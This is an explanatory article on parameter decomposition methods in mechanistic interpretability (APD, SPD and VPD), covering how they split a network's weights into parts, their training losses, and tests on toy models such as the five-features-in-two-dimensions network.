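# Parameter decomposition and the number of mechanisms in a neural network

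## What would it mean for a network's computation to split into few mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that split a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into a sum of simpler parts. Each method then checks how many of those parts the network needs to produce its output on a given input. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. The three versions so far are attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from January 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from the spring of 2026. Largely the same researchers developed all three, first at Apollo Research and later at the interpretability company Goodfire.

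Researchers who use parameter decomposition hope that the parts it finds will be the network's mechanisms, meaning separable pieces of its computation. If there were few mechanisms, people could study the network piece by piece. "Few" can refer to either of two counts. The total count is the number of parts that a decomposition uses over a whole dataset, and the per-input count is the number it needs on one input, or at one position in a text. A network could have an enormous number of mechanisms in total and use only a handful on each input.

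### Why the obvious units are doubtful

A network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers, called activations, by a grid of weights (a matrix) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of the resulting list is a neuron. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each attention layer has several attention heads that run in parallel and move information from one position in the text to another. The MLP layers contain the neurons and process each position separately.

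*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced APD, gives reasons to distrust neurons, heads and layers as mechanisms, even though they are convenient units that the architecture already marks off. Earlier research suggests that what a network represents often spans several neurons, heads or even layers. Networks also appear to use superposition, meaning that they represent more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. A single neuron then takes part in many unrelated features. According to Braun and colleagues, a neuron-by-neuron account of such a network would be perfectly accurate but needlessly long.

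The case against neurons is contested. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the learned features that many researchers had adopted in their place. This result covers only MLP layers, so it does not address the doubts about attention heads.

Those learned features come from sparse autoencoders, the best-known tool of an approach that works on activations instead of weights. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. This describes the results of the network's computation, and it is hard to work out the computation from its results. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature typically combines a very large number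 of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing features through an MLP layer can produce unmanageably large circuits. They instead used a transcoder, a sparse replacement for a layer that learns to imitate the layer's output from its input.

Both tools are prone to feature splitting, the tendency to report more and narrower units when given a larger dictionary. Suppose a layer only rotates a plane by a quarter turn. A transcoder can imitate it with eight entries, each covering one range of input directions, or more closely with eighty entries that cover narrower ranges and fire less often. Nothing in the layer determines how many entries to use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses a linear layer of this sort to explain feature splitting. Where splitting occurs, the total count reflects the size of the dictionary at least as much as the structure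 of the network.

### Weights as a sum of parts

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights of the network being studied, called the target model. These weights can be treated as a set of matrices or laid end to end as one long vector. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a language model with about 67 million weights, so the model's vector has about 67 million entries. The methods look for a useful way to write the target model's vector as a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. Each component has an entry for every weight, so it can span multiple neurons, heads and layers.

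Storing many components of that size takes a lot of memory. SPD and VPD therefore use smaller pieces called subcomponents, each a rank-one matrix within a single weight matrix. A rank-one matrix is the product of two vectors, u and v, written uvᵀ. Applied to an input x, it gives (v·x)u. The number v·x measures how far the input points along v, and the output is always a multiple of u. The usual shorthand is that the matrix reads the direction v and writes the direction u. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it, and it cannot exceed the number of rows or the number of columns. A decomposition can use more subcomponents than the rank, and superposition is a reason to do so.

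An input needs a part if removing that part changes the output. Removing a part is called ablation. These methods do it by multiplying the part by a number from 0 to 1, called its mask, before adding the parts together again. A mask of 0 removes the part entirely, a mask of 1 leaves it unchanged, and anything in between removes some of it.

We need a measure of how much an ablation changes the output. A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the target model's probabilities P with the ablated model's probabilities Q by summing P log(P/Q) over all tokens. It is zero only when the two agree. Cross-entropy is the average of −log of the probability the ablated model gave to the token that actually came next, and doesn't depend on the target model's probabilities. Suppose the target model gives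 "her" a probability of 0.8 and "his" 0.2, and an ablation changes both to 0.5. The KL divergence is about 0.19 whichever word comes next. If the next word is "his", the cross-entropy on that word falls from 1.61 to 0.69, which counts as an improvement even though the ablation has damaged the behavior under study. Such cases mostly average out over a large body of text, but KL divergence tests more directly whether a part was idle.

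### Five features in two dimensions

A tiny network shows why the two counts can pull apart. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to study superposition. It takes five numbers, squeezes them into two, and tries to recover the original five, computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a matrix with two rows and five columns and b is a list of constants. Most inputs are zero in most positions, so usually few of the five features are present at once. After training, the five columns of W can settle at the corners of a regular pentagon. Rounded, and with one corner placed on an axis, W looks like this:

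| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Hidden dimension 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

W has rank two, so two rank-one parts are enough to build it. The simplest choice is one part per row. Each part then reads a mixture of all five inputs and writes to a single hidden dimension. When only feature 2 is present, the hidden activations should be (0.31, 0.95). Delete the first part and they become (0, 0.95); delete the second and they become (0.31, 0). Both parts are necessary. (Feature 1 gets by with one part, but only because its corner sits exactly on an axis. Turn the pentagon by a few degrees and the exception disappears.)

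The other way is to use five parts, one per column. Each part maps one input feature to its corner of the pentagon. When only feature 2 is present, the other four parts multiply an input of zero, so deleting or halving them doesn't change the hidden activations. In the second half of the network, where Wᵀ turns two numbers back into five, the directions overlap, so the parts for absent features pick up a little interference. According to Braun and colleagues, this interference should fall below the threshold set by the ReLU and the learned constants.

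The row version has two parts and generally needs both for an input. The column version has five parts and needs one for each feature present, so it needs fewer than the row version when one feature is present, the same number with two, and more with three or more. If each feature appears independently with probability p, the column version needs 5p parts on average and the row version about 2(1 − (1 − p)⁵). These averages are equal near p = 0.35. Below that, the column version needs fewer parts per input on average, although it has more in total.

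APD and SPD both split the matrix into its columns. Braun and colleagues found that each APD component closely matched one column. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for the same matrix; five learned one column each, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, could not have produced this split because it returns no more parts than the matrix's rank, which is two.

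### The criteria and the bet behind them

The preference for columns follows from three criteria that Braun and colleagues set out. Faithfulness means that the parts sum to the target model's weights, which is stricter than matching its behavior because quite different weights can produce the same outputs. Minimality means using as few parts as possible on any one input. Simplicity means that each part uses as little machinery as possible, which in practice means low rank and few layers. These criteria can conflict, so the methods weight them against one another in a single training objective. All three methods also require the output to stay the same when unneeded parts are fully or partly removed, in any combination. APD only estimates whether this holds, SPD trains for it with random removals, and VPD adds removals chosen to do as much damage as possible.

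Behind these stands the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the shortest adequate description of something is the best one. Braun and colleagues turn it into a cost in bits. To describe what the network does on an input, one lists the parts in use. With C parts in the dictionary, naming one takes log₂C bits, and recording how strongly it acts takes α bits for each unit of its rank. Applied to the pentagon, with a single feature present, the formula gives:

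| Decomposition of W | Total count | Per-input count | Cost in bits | Cost if α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix as one rank-two part | 1 | 1 | 2α | 16 |
| Two rows | 2 | 2 | 2α + 2 | 18 |
| Five columns | 5 | 1 | α + 2.32 | 10.32 |

Splitting the matrix into columns gives a shorter description here for any α above 2.32. Below that, leaving the matrix whole gives a shorter one, and at α = 0 the formula merges all parts of any network into one. As α grows without limit, the network splits entirely into rank-one pieces. Braun and colleagues describe α as a setting for the resolution of the decomposition. The number of mechanisms in a network therefore depends partly on how fine a description the investigator asks for. SPD and VPD fix the resolution by making every subcomponent rank one, and leave the grouping of subcomponents into larger components as a separate step.

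Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same extent. Otherwise, they argue, there would be no separable units to find. The assumption is somewhat plausible, since a weight has no effect when the activations have no component along the direction it reads, or when the ReLU neuron it feeds stays at zero. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the same research gives the example of a language model whose weights may encode that Paris is the capital of France. On prompts unrelated to this fact, one should be able to remove it from the model without harm.

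The methods also rely on a second assumption, that mechanisms add together in the weights, so that subtracting one leaves the others intact. Braun and colleagues call this parameter linearity. It held approximately in the toy networks they studied, and they regard it as an empirical question for larger ones. It is also uncertain whether larger networks have mechanisms at all. According to a footnote in the VPD paper, one would first have to accept, philosophically, that they do.

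### What would count as evidence

Training pushes down the number of parts selected for each input, so a low count partly reflects the method's design. The claim that each input uses few mechanisms gains support if those few parts closely reproduce the target model's probabilities. If the output degrades badly, the method has discarded things the network was using.

The number of parts active on each input also has to be compared with a baseline. A full-rank 768-by-768 matrix can always be split into 768 rank-one parts, nearly all of them active on every input, but such a split is uninformative. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore advise comparing the per-input count with the rank of the original matrices and expecting it to be much smaller. A count near the rank would be evidence against the network using only a few parts on each input.

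The most informative test of the total number of mechanisms is to rerun the method with more parts available. A total that levels off suggests that the number is a property of the network, whereas one that keeps growing as more parts are made available suggests feature splitting. Even a stable total may not count as "few". Goodfire describes the roughly 10,000 subcomponents that VPD found in 24 weight matrices as "relatively few", but the phrase doesn't specify what they are few relative to. A network that stored a million unrelated facts and used one at a time would have a tiny count per input and a huge total, and it would be wrong to report only one of these figures as its number of mechanisms.

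A decomposition method should also be able to show that part of a network does not split. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in the SPD paper by inserting a two-by-two identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, into the middle of the pentagon network. All five features go through it. SPD kept two subcomponents of noticeable size, the fewest that can sum to a rank-two matrix, and they count as one mechanism because almost every input needs both. A transcoder could have kept adding entries for ever narrower ranges of input, but SPD had no advantage in doing so because its parts must sum to the weights and are tested by ablation.

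Two decompositions would score very well on the counts but explain nothing. The first treats the whole network as a single component. It sums to the weights exactly, and the total number of components and the number used on each input both equal one. The simplicity requirement is meant to exclude this decomposition, since a component as complicated as the network is no easier to understand than the network. The second works like a lookup table. It invents a separate component for each training input, which produces the right output on that input, and adds one leftover component to make the sum match the weights. The per-input count is again one, and each invented component can have low rank, so the simplicity requirement doesn't exclude it. This lookup table could be detected from its total, which grows with the data, but Braun and colleagues describe a similar decomposition, with an invented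 specialist network for each task, whose total need not grow that way. Such components work only while all the others stay switched off, so the methods also test what happens when some of the supposedly inactive components are switched back on.

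## How do attribution-based and stochastic decomposition divide up the weights?

APD and SPD both keep the target model's weights fixed and train a set of candidate parts to reduce a combined loss, which measures how far the parts are from meeting the criteria. Each training step runs a batch of inputs through the target model and through a network rebuilt from some of the parts, then compares the outputs. The two methods differ mainly in how they decide which parts an input needs. That decision determines the per-input count, so its details matter to anyone who wants to treat the count as a fact about the network.

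### Full-size components and their attributions

APD gives each component as many entries as the target model has weights. Write θ* for the vector of the target model's weights and P₁, …, P_C for the components. The faithfulness loss is

L_faithfulness = ‖θ* − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C)‖²

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries. It is zero only if the components sum exactly to the weights. Training brings the sum close to the weights but leaves a small gap. VPD later closed this gap with an extra part for each matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues define in the VPD paper as the difference between the matrix and its subcomponents. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results, stay outside the decomposition. Braun and colleagues treat them all as one component that is always on, and SPD does the same.

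The researcher chooses C before training, usually making it larger than the expected number of mechanisms, because components can "die", meaning that no input in the data activates them anymore. Braun and colleagues started with 130 components for a network in which they expected 100 mechanisms. The total count is therefore the number of components that stay in use, which can be at most C.

For each input, APD has to find out which components the output depends on. An exact answer would require a separate run of the network for every combination of removed components. With 130 components there are about 10³⁹ combinations, even without partial removals. APD uses gradients instead. The gradient of an output with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes when that weight changes slightly. Multiplying each weight's gradient by the component's entry for that weight, and adding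 up the products, gives an estimate of how far the output would move if the whole component disappeared. APD squares this estimate, averages over the network's outputs and takes the square root:

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ ( Σᵢ (∂fₒ/∂θᵢ) · P_c,ᵢ )² ]

Here fₒ is output number o, d is the number of outputs, and i runs over all the weights. The result, A_c(x), is the attribution of component c on input x. Computing it takes one forward pass through the target model, then one backward pass per output to compute gradients. This takes little compute for a toy network with five outputs, but a language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands. Braun and colleagues think a sampling technique might reduce the work to a single backward pass.

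### Selecting components and running the network again

APD uses the attributions to select components through a method called batch top-k. It pools the attributions for all the inputs in a batch and keeps the largest, so that an average of k components are selected per input. Some inputs need more components than others, and batch top-k allows for this, whereas ordinary top-k would select exactly k components on every input. To decompose the pentagon network, Braun and colleagues used batches of 2,048 inputs and k = 0.211, which comes to 432 selections per batch. The value can be below one because each of the five features appeared with a probability of only 5%, so about 77% of the inputs contained no feature and needed no component.

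APD then adds up the selected components for each input and runs the network a second time with this sum, κ(x), in place of the full weights. The minimality loss measures how far the new output is from the original one:

L_minimality = D( f(x | θ*), f(x | κ(x)) )

D can be the KL divergence, or the mean squared error for networks whose outputs are not probabilities. Reducing this loss makes the selected components better reproduce the target model's behavior on that input, which should also raise their attributions on similar inputs. This loss does not update the components that were not selected.

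Matching outputs may be too weak a test, because the selected components could produce the right output by a different computation. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the second run to match the target model's activations at certain points inside the network. They did not want to match all the activations, because those before each nonlinearity should also contain interference from unused mechanisms, and reproducing it would require components that the input does not need. How many of the activations to match remained an open problem.

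### Keeping each component simple

The simplicity loss penalizes the one-component decomposition described earlier, which the other two losses would allow. Ideally, it would penalize each selected component's rank, summed over all the matrices in which the component has entries. But rank is a whole number, and gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

APD uses singular values instead. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces that read mutually perpendicular directions and write mutually perpendicular directions. The singular values λ₁, λ₂, … are the sizes of these pieces, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. The simplicity loss adds up a power of each singular value, over every matrix of every selected component:

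L_simplicity = Σ over selected components, matrices and m of |λ_m|^p

Braun and colleagues call this quantity a Schatten p-norm, raised to the power p. When p is below 1, the loss is lower for a few large singular values than for many small ones with the same sum. At p = 0.9, the loss is 3.48 for a matrix with a single singular value of 4, 3.73 for one with two singular values of 2, and 4 for one with four singular values of 1. At p = 1, the loss is 4 for all three, though it still tends to push small singular values to zero. The APD experiments used either p = 0.9 or p = 1.

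Recomputing the singular values of every component at every training step would be slow, so Braun and colleagues store each matrix of a component as a sum of rank-one pieces from the start and penalize the size of each piece. Training then tends to align the pieces with the ones a singular value decomposition would give.

The loss penalizes size as well as rank, so components come out slightly too small, by about a tenth in the pentagon network. Faithfulness counteracts this, since components that are too small no longer sum to the weights. The loss also favors components that stay within one layer, because rank is defined only for individual matrices. If one network performs a computation in one layer and another spreads it over two, the second may have a higher total rank. The per-input count could then depend partly on how the network lays out a computation, which the method was supposed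 to ignore.

### From bits to losses

Braun and colleagues derive minimality and simplicity from the cost in bits introduced above. Listing only the components in use saves bits as long as there are few of them. With 100 rank-one components and α = 8, stating how strongly every component acts takes 800 bits, while the list takes 14.6 bits per entry, so the list is shorter as long as no more than 54 components act. Summed over the components in use, the cost for one input is

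log₂C × (number of components in use) + α × (total rank of the components in use)

The first term corresponds to minimality and the second to simplicity. APD cannot minimize either directly because both are whole-number counts. In place of rank, it minimizes the loss on singular values. It fixes the number of components at k and minimizes the resulting error in the output. A low error at a small k shows that a short description exists, but a high error could mean either that the input needs more components or that training failed to find the right ones.

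The full training objective is

L = L_faithfulness + β · L_minimality + α · L_simplicity

and it no longer measures anything in bits. The coefficients are settings that researchers adjust until the decomposition works. Across their experiments Braun and colleagues used values of β from 1 to 10 and values of α from 0.7 to 20. They also describe a version without k, which adds the penalty |A_c(x)|^p for each component's attribution, so that the number in use can settle at whatever level training finds. Early trials of this version worked less well, for reasons they did not identify.

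The coding formula barely penalizes a large total number of components, C. C appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 100 components to 200 adds one bit for each component in use, and the formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the components themselves. A decomposition with an enormous number of components can therefore score well if each input uses few of them. Any substantial pressure toward a small total has to come from the other requirements, which are that the components sum to the weights and that removing the unused ones preserves the output.

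### What stops APD from scaling

Memory is the most obvious obstacle. Splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 full-size components would require storing 280 billion values, which take up more than a terabyte at four bytes each. Braun and colleagues put the worst case at roughly N² values for a network with N weights, because they expect a network to have at most about as many mechanisms as weights.

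A rank-one matrix takes far less space to store than a full matrix because two vectors define it. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.36 million entries, while a rank-one part of it needs 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 values. Ten thousand such parts take 38.4 million values, somewhat more than the 28 million weights of the network in the example. This reduction depends on most mechanisms having a low rank. Braun and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this: many mechanisms can share a network without interfering with one another only if each has a low rank or occupies few layers.

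The need to choose k is a more serious problem for counting mechanisms. The researcher sets k, and APD selects k components per input on average, whatever the network does. The evidence for how many mechanisms are in use is therefore the error that remains at a given k, not k itself.

An experiment by Braun and colleagues shows that the choice of k can also lead APD to merge some mechanisms or divide them. The network applies the ReLU function to 100 input features using only 50 neurons. Each feature is present with a probability of 1%, so an input contains one feature on average, and the natural choice is k = 1. But the number of features varies from batch to batch, and roughly half the batches contain more than k = 1 allows for. APD can reduce its error on those batches by letting one component handle two features, and it did so more often with k = 1 than with k = 1.28. With k = 1.28, almost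 every batch had selections left over, and APD spread the computation for some features over several components. When Braun and colleagues then allowed only one component per input, the error became large for a noticeable share of the features.

The researchers could work out a sensible k here because they had generated the data, but nobody knows the corresponding value for a language model. One could train APD with many values of k and look for the smallest that keeps the error low, but in the SPD paper Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD finds the right components only within a very narrow range of settings, even on toy models. They also suspect that a poorly chosen k led APD to split the output matrix of the 50-neuron network into 100 components when it should have been one.

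The attributions are also unreliable, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas removing a component can be a large one. Braun and colleagues give the example of a saturated softmax. An attention head uses the softmax function to turn scores into proportions, which determine how much information it takes from each position in the text. In a head that chooses between two positions, one component might account for the whole of a 10-point score difference in favor of the first. The head then takes 99.995% of its information from the first position. Small changes in the score hardly affect this figure, so the gradient method estimates that removing the component would change it by about 0.05 percentage points. Removing the component would actually make the scores equal and reduce the figure to 50%, a change about a thousand times as large.

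When a mistake like this keeps a component from being selected in APD, the minimality loss trains other components to perform its function, and their attributions rise. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that systematic errors in the attributions can in this way lead the whole decomposition toward the wrong parts.

### A definition based on gradients alone

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, rely on gradients more heavily than APD does and drop the requirement that the parts sum to the weights. Their method, known as L3D, takes the network's output on one input and its output on another, randomly chosen input. It computes the gradient of the divergence between the two with respect to all the weights. (The second output is necessary because an output's divergence from itself is already at its minimum, where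 the gradient is zero.) L3D then learns a set of low-rank directions, each with an entry for every weight, such that a few of them can approximately rebuild the gradient for any pair:

∇D ≈ V_out Λ V_in ∇D

V_in measures how strongly the gradient involves each direction, Λ keeps the largest of these values and sets the rest to zero, and V_out converts the result back into a vector of weights. By this definition, an input uses a direction if moving the weights slightly along it would move the output toward or away from the network's output for another input. The direction has no natural size and could equally well point the opposite way, so it isn't obvious what removing it would mean.

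L3D recovered one direction per feature in the pentagon network, with an error of 19% in rebuilding the gradients. As in APD, the number of directions used per input is a setting. Chrisman and colleagues set it to an average of 10% of the directions in every experiment, so a decomposition into five directions used half a direction per input. They think this explains much of the 32% error on a network that squares each of five inputs. For one attention block of tiny-stories-8M, a small language model, they used 100 directions, or an average of ten per input. Most of the directions seemed to have a recognizable role, such as completing a common phrase, but the error was 40%. With so much of the gradient missing, ten is not a credible estimate of how many mechanisms the block uses at a time.

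### Predicting how much of a part can go

SPD keeps the requirement that the parts sum to the weights, and does without both the attributions and k. It writes every weight matrix W of the target model as a sum of rank-one subcomponents,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

where C can be larger than the rank of W. The faithfulness loss is again the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over all the weights. There is no simplicity loss, because each subcomponent already has the lowest possible rank and lies within a single matrix. This also removes the pressure that made APD's components too small.

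SPD then has to determine, for every input, how far it can ablate each subcomponent without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues express this as a causal importance g between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means the subcomponent can be fully ablated, 1 means all of it must be kept, and 0.95 means up to 5% of it can be ablated. Measuring these values directly would lead to the same combinatorial explosion as before, so SPD trains a causal importance function to predict them.

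In the original version, every subcomponent has its own predictor, a tiny network that receives a single number, v·a, where a is the list of activations that the target model feeds into the matrix. This number measures how strongly the input contains the direction that the subcomponent reads. In most of the experiments, the predictor has 16 hidden neurons and 49 adjustable values, which is few compared with the number of values in a subcomponent's two vectors when the matrix is large. A final step replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. A smooth curve such as the sigmoid would only approach these limits, so no subcomponent would ever count as completely unimportant. During training, SPD gives the flat parts of this final function a slight slope, because a predictor on a perfectly flat part would receive no gradient and could get stuck.

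A predictor whose only input is v·a lacks some relevant information. Suppose v·a is the same on two inputs, but on one of them a later layer discards the subcomponent's output. The subcomponent is important only on the other input, yet the predictor has to assign it the same importance on both. If that importance is set high enough to preserve the network's output, the per-input count of important subcomponents will be too high. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that information from later layers may be necessary and suggest giving the predictors inputs from more of the network. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, redesigned the causal importance function for sequences such as text.

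### Random masks

SPD tests the predictions by ablating every subcomponent by a random amount within the range that its importance allows. For each one it draws a random number r, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and computes the mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r

If a subcomponent's importance g is 0.2 and the random draw r is 0.5, its mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the network runs with 60% of that subcomponent. Importance sets the mask's lower limit, so other draws could have given any value from 0.2 to 1. The mask is always 1 when g is 1, but it can fall anywhere from 0 to 1 when g is 0, so even a subcomponent with zero importance is partly present most of the time.

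After multiplying each subcomponent by its mask, SPD adds them up into new matrices W′ and compares the output of the resulting network with that of the target model. The stochastic reconstruction loss is the average difference over S random draws:

L_stochastic = (1/S) Σₛ D( f(x | W′(rₛ)), f(x | W) )

A low loss should mean that the output stays about the same under any combination of allowed masks, though training can test only a sample of these combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw of masks per training step was enough, since the draws accumulate over many thousands of steps. VPD later added adversarially chosen masks.

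Masking every subcomponent in the network at once makes the loss noisy, so SPD adds a layerwise loss. It masks the subcomponents of one matrix, leaves the other matrices intact, compares the final output with the target model's, and repeats this for every matrix. In principle the layerwise loss adds no new requirement, because leaving the other matrices intact is the same as drawing r = 1 for all their subcomponents. But it does add computation. With one draw per step, a network of 24 matrices needs 25 masked runs per batch instead of one, plus the run of the target model.

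Random masks also change how training corrects its mistakes. APD ignores unselected components, so a wrong selection can persist. In SPD, nearly every subcomponent is at least partly present in nearly every run and receives a gradient. If a predictor gives a needed subcomponent too low an importance, the output gets worse whenever its randomly drawn mask value is low, and training raises the importance.

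SPD's definition of causal importance affects how redundant subcomponents are counted. Suppose two subcomponents do the same job, so that removing either one leaves the output intact but removing both does not. SPD has to give at least one of them a high importance, since otherwise the masks could remove both at once. A subcomponent can thus be important even though removing it alone would leave the output intact. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish causal importance from causal dependence for this reason, and note that networks can sometimes compensate for an ablation.

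### The penalty on importance

So far the predictors could do perfectly well by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1 on every input. All the masks would then equal 1, and the output would match as long as the subcomponents summed to the weights. To prevent this, SPD charges for importance:

L_importance = Σ |g|^p

where the sum runs over all subcomponents in all matrices and p is a positive number. The full objective is

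L = L_faithfulness + β₁ · L_stochastic + β₂ · L_layerwise + β₃ · L_importance

The penalty lowers the importances, and the reconstruction losses raise them where lowering them makes the output worse. The subcomponents also change during training, since directions needed on fewer inputs allow a lower penalty. The per-input count is the number of subcomponents whose importance stays above zero or a small threshold. It can vary between inputs, and nobody has to set its average in advance.

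The penalty discourages needless splitting, which distinguishes it from the similar-looking penalties in sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's penalty typically depends on how strongly its features are active. With p = 2, a feature with an activation of 1 adds a penalty of 1. If two identical features share the work, each with an activation of 0.5, the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so splitting lowers the penalty. For this reason such methods keep p at 1 or below. If a subcomponent uvᵀ that an input fully needs is instead split into two copies of ½uvᵀ, the output depends fully on both. If each had an importance of 0.5, the masks could remove up to half of each, and the network would sometimes run with only half of the original subcomponent. Both importances therefore have to stay near 1, and the penalty rises from 1 to 2 for any value of p. Bushnaq and colleagues used p = 2 in most of their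 experiments.

This argument applies when the same inputs need both halves. If some inputs need only one half, splitting can lower the penalty, and SPD should then make the split, as it does when it divides the pentagon matrix into columns.

Training controls the total number of subcomponents less directly. A subcomponent that is unnecessary on every input has zero importance throughout, so adding it to the dictionary doesn't increase the penalty. Random masks do limit the total, because they still include unused subcomponents in the network in random amounts, and these must not disrupt the output. VPD also adds a penalty that depends on how often each subcomponent is used across the data.

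SPD still has a setting that influences the per-input count, the coefficient β₃. Any value above zero would work if training had no random noise, arithmetic had unlimited precision, and idle mechanisms had no effect on the output, but real networks do not meet these conditions. When Bushnaq and colleagues set β₃ too low for the network with 50 neurons, a single feature activated many subcomponents of the input matrix. When they set it too high, importances that should have been 1 dropped far below it, and the reconstruction losses went up. The workable values differed between toy networks by a factor of 600, from 0.000005 to 0.003. Bushnaq and colleagues still consider β₃ much more forgiving than APD's k. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* also describes SPD as more stable, though it calls SPD's sensitivity to settings "non-trivial".

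Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several ways to choose β₃ when a network's full set of mechanisms is unknown. The rebuilt network should perform almost as well as the target model, with any remaining error no larger than interference between overlapping mechanisms could plausibly cause. At least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs. Researchers can also check whether SPD finds mechanisms they already know about. For example, it should split the matrix that turns tokens into activations into one mechanism for each token in the vocabulary. If a model has no known mechanisms to check, researchers can insert an identity matrix at some layer and adjust the settings until SPD returns it as a single high-rank component.

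## Do the methods find the right mechanisms when the answer is known?

Researchers first tested APD and SPD on toy models, whose decomposed matrices hold between ten and about 100,000 weights. They trained each network on a task made up of simple functions, predicted what the parts of its weights should be, and compared the prediction with what the method returned. This test is reliable only if the prediction is correct. Anyone can check the prediction for the smallest networks by reading the weights, but for a larger network, the researchers changed their minds about the right answer after SPD gave a different result from APD.

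### Matching the columns

Braun and colleagues expected the pentagon network to split into one part for each column of the matrix W. They call the columns "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth. This caution is fair because the argument for the columns, given earlier, uses the same criteria that the method optimizes. Braun and colleagues also trained a network with 40 features in 10 dimensions, which should split into 40 parts.

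Two scores measure the match. Write Wⱼ for column j of the matrix, P_c,ⱼ for the same column of part c, and n for the number of features. The first score finds the part that best matches each column in direction and averages the cosines of the angles:

direction score = (1/n) Σⱼ max_c cos(P_c,ⱼ, Wⱼ)

The second takes those best-matching parts and averages the ratio of their length to the true length:

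size score = (1/n) Σⱼ ‖P_c(j),ⱼ‖ / ‖Wⱼ‖

Both equal 1 for a perfect match. The last two rows of the table are for the same networks with an identity matrix inserted in the middle.

| Network | APD direction | APD size | SPD direction | SPD size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
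| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's components point within about five degrees of the right directions but are between 6% and 11% too small. SPD's components point in the right directions and are within about 3% of the right sizes.

A single component equal to the whole of W would also score 1 on both measures, because the scores only measure whether some part matches each column. SPD could not get a perfect score this way on the pentagon network, because each of its parts is rank-one and writes only one direction, while the five columns point in five different directions. For APD, the evidence that the columns ended up in separate components comes from plots of the components.

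Braun and colleagues also found APD very brittle to train on the pentagon network. They got their results only after computing the attributions from APD's components instead of the target model, a change that did not help elsewhere. They suspect that five directions packed into two dimensions interfere too much, so they added the larger network. SPD gave the same result from different random starting points and needed less adjustment.

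### A matrix that should stay whole

The inserted identity matrix tests whether a method can leave something undivided. SPD passed this test in the pentagon network, where it found the expected seven subcomponents, five for W and two for the identity matrix. In the larger network, it also found the expected 40 for W and 10 for the identity matrix. APD did not recover the expected parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues found these networks unmanageably difficult to decompose with it.

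These networks also show that a single undivided block can account for most of the per-input count. When an input to the larger network contains one feature, it needs one subcomponent of W and all ten of the identity matrix. That makes 11 subcomponents, but the researchers count only two mechanisms. The total alone doesn't show whether there are 11 separate mechanisms or one of high rank and one of rank one. Telling these apart requires checking which subcomponents are always important together.

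### One hundred functions, fifty neurons

The next network, the one mentioned earlier that applies ReLU to 100 features with only 50 neurons, is harder to judge. Each feature xᵢ has a 1% chance of being present, and when present it takes a value from −1 to 1. A fixed random matrix, W_E, gives each feature its own direction in the residual stream, a list of 1,000 activations that runs past the MLP layer. The layer takes input from the stream through an input matrix, applies its 50 neurons, and adds the result back through an output matrix. The transpose of W_E then turns the stream into 100 outputs, and training pushes output i toward xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Since the stream already carries xᵢ, the MLP layer seems to need to compute only the 100 ReLU functions.

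The trained network had a lower error than the obvious solution, which gives 50 of these functions a neuron each and ignores the other 50. Several neurons contributed to each function, and each neuron contributed to several functions. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They expected the decomposition to have one part for each function, with every part spread over many neurons.

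Braun and colleagues calculated how much each neuron contributes to each function by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads the function's input feature by how strongly it affects the function's output. APD learned one component for each of the 100 functions, using the same neurons as the target model, though again with some shrinkage. They then removed half the components at random. The error rose only a little when they kept the components for the features present, but it rose a lot when they removed those too. Some components also computed part of the function for a second feature, so removing them increased the error whenever that feature was present.

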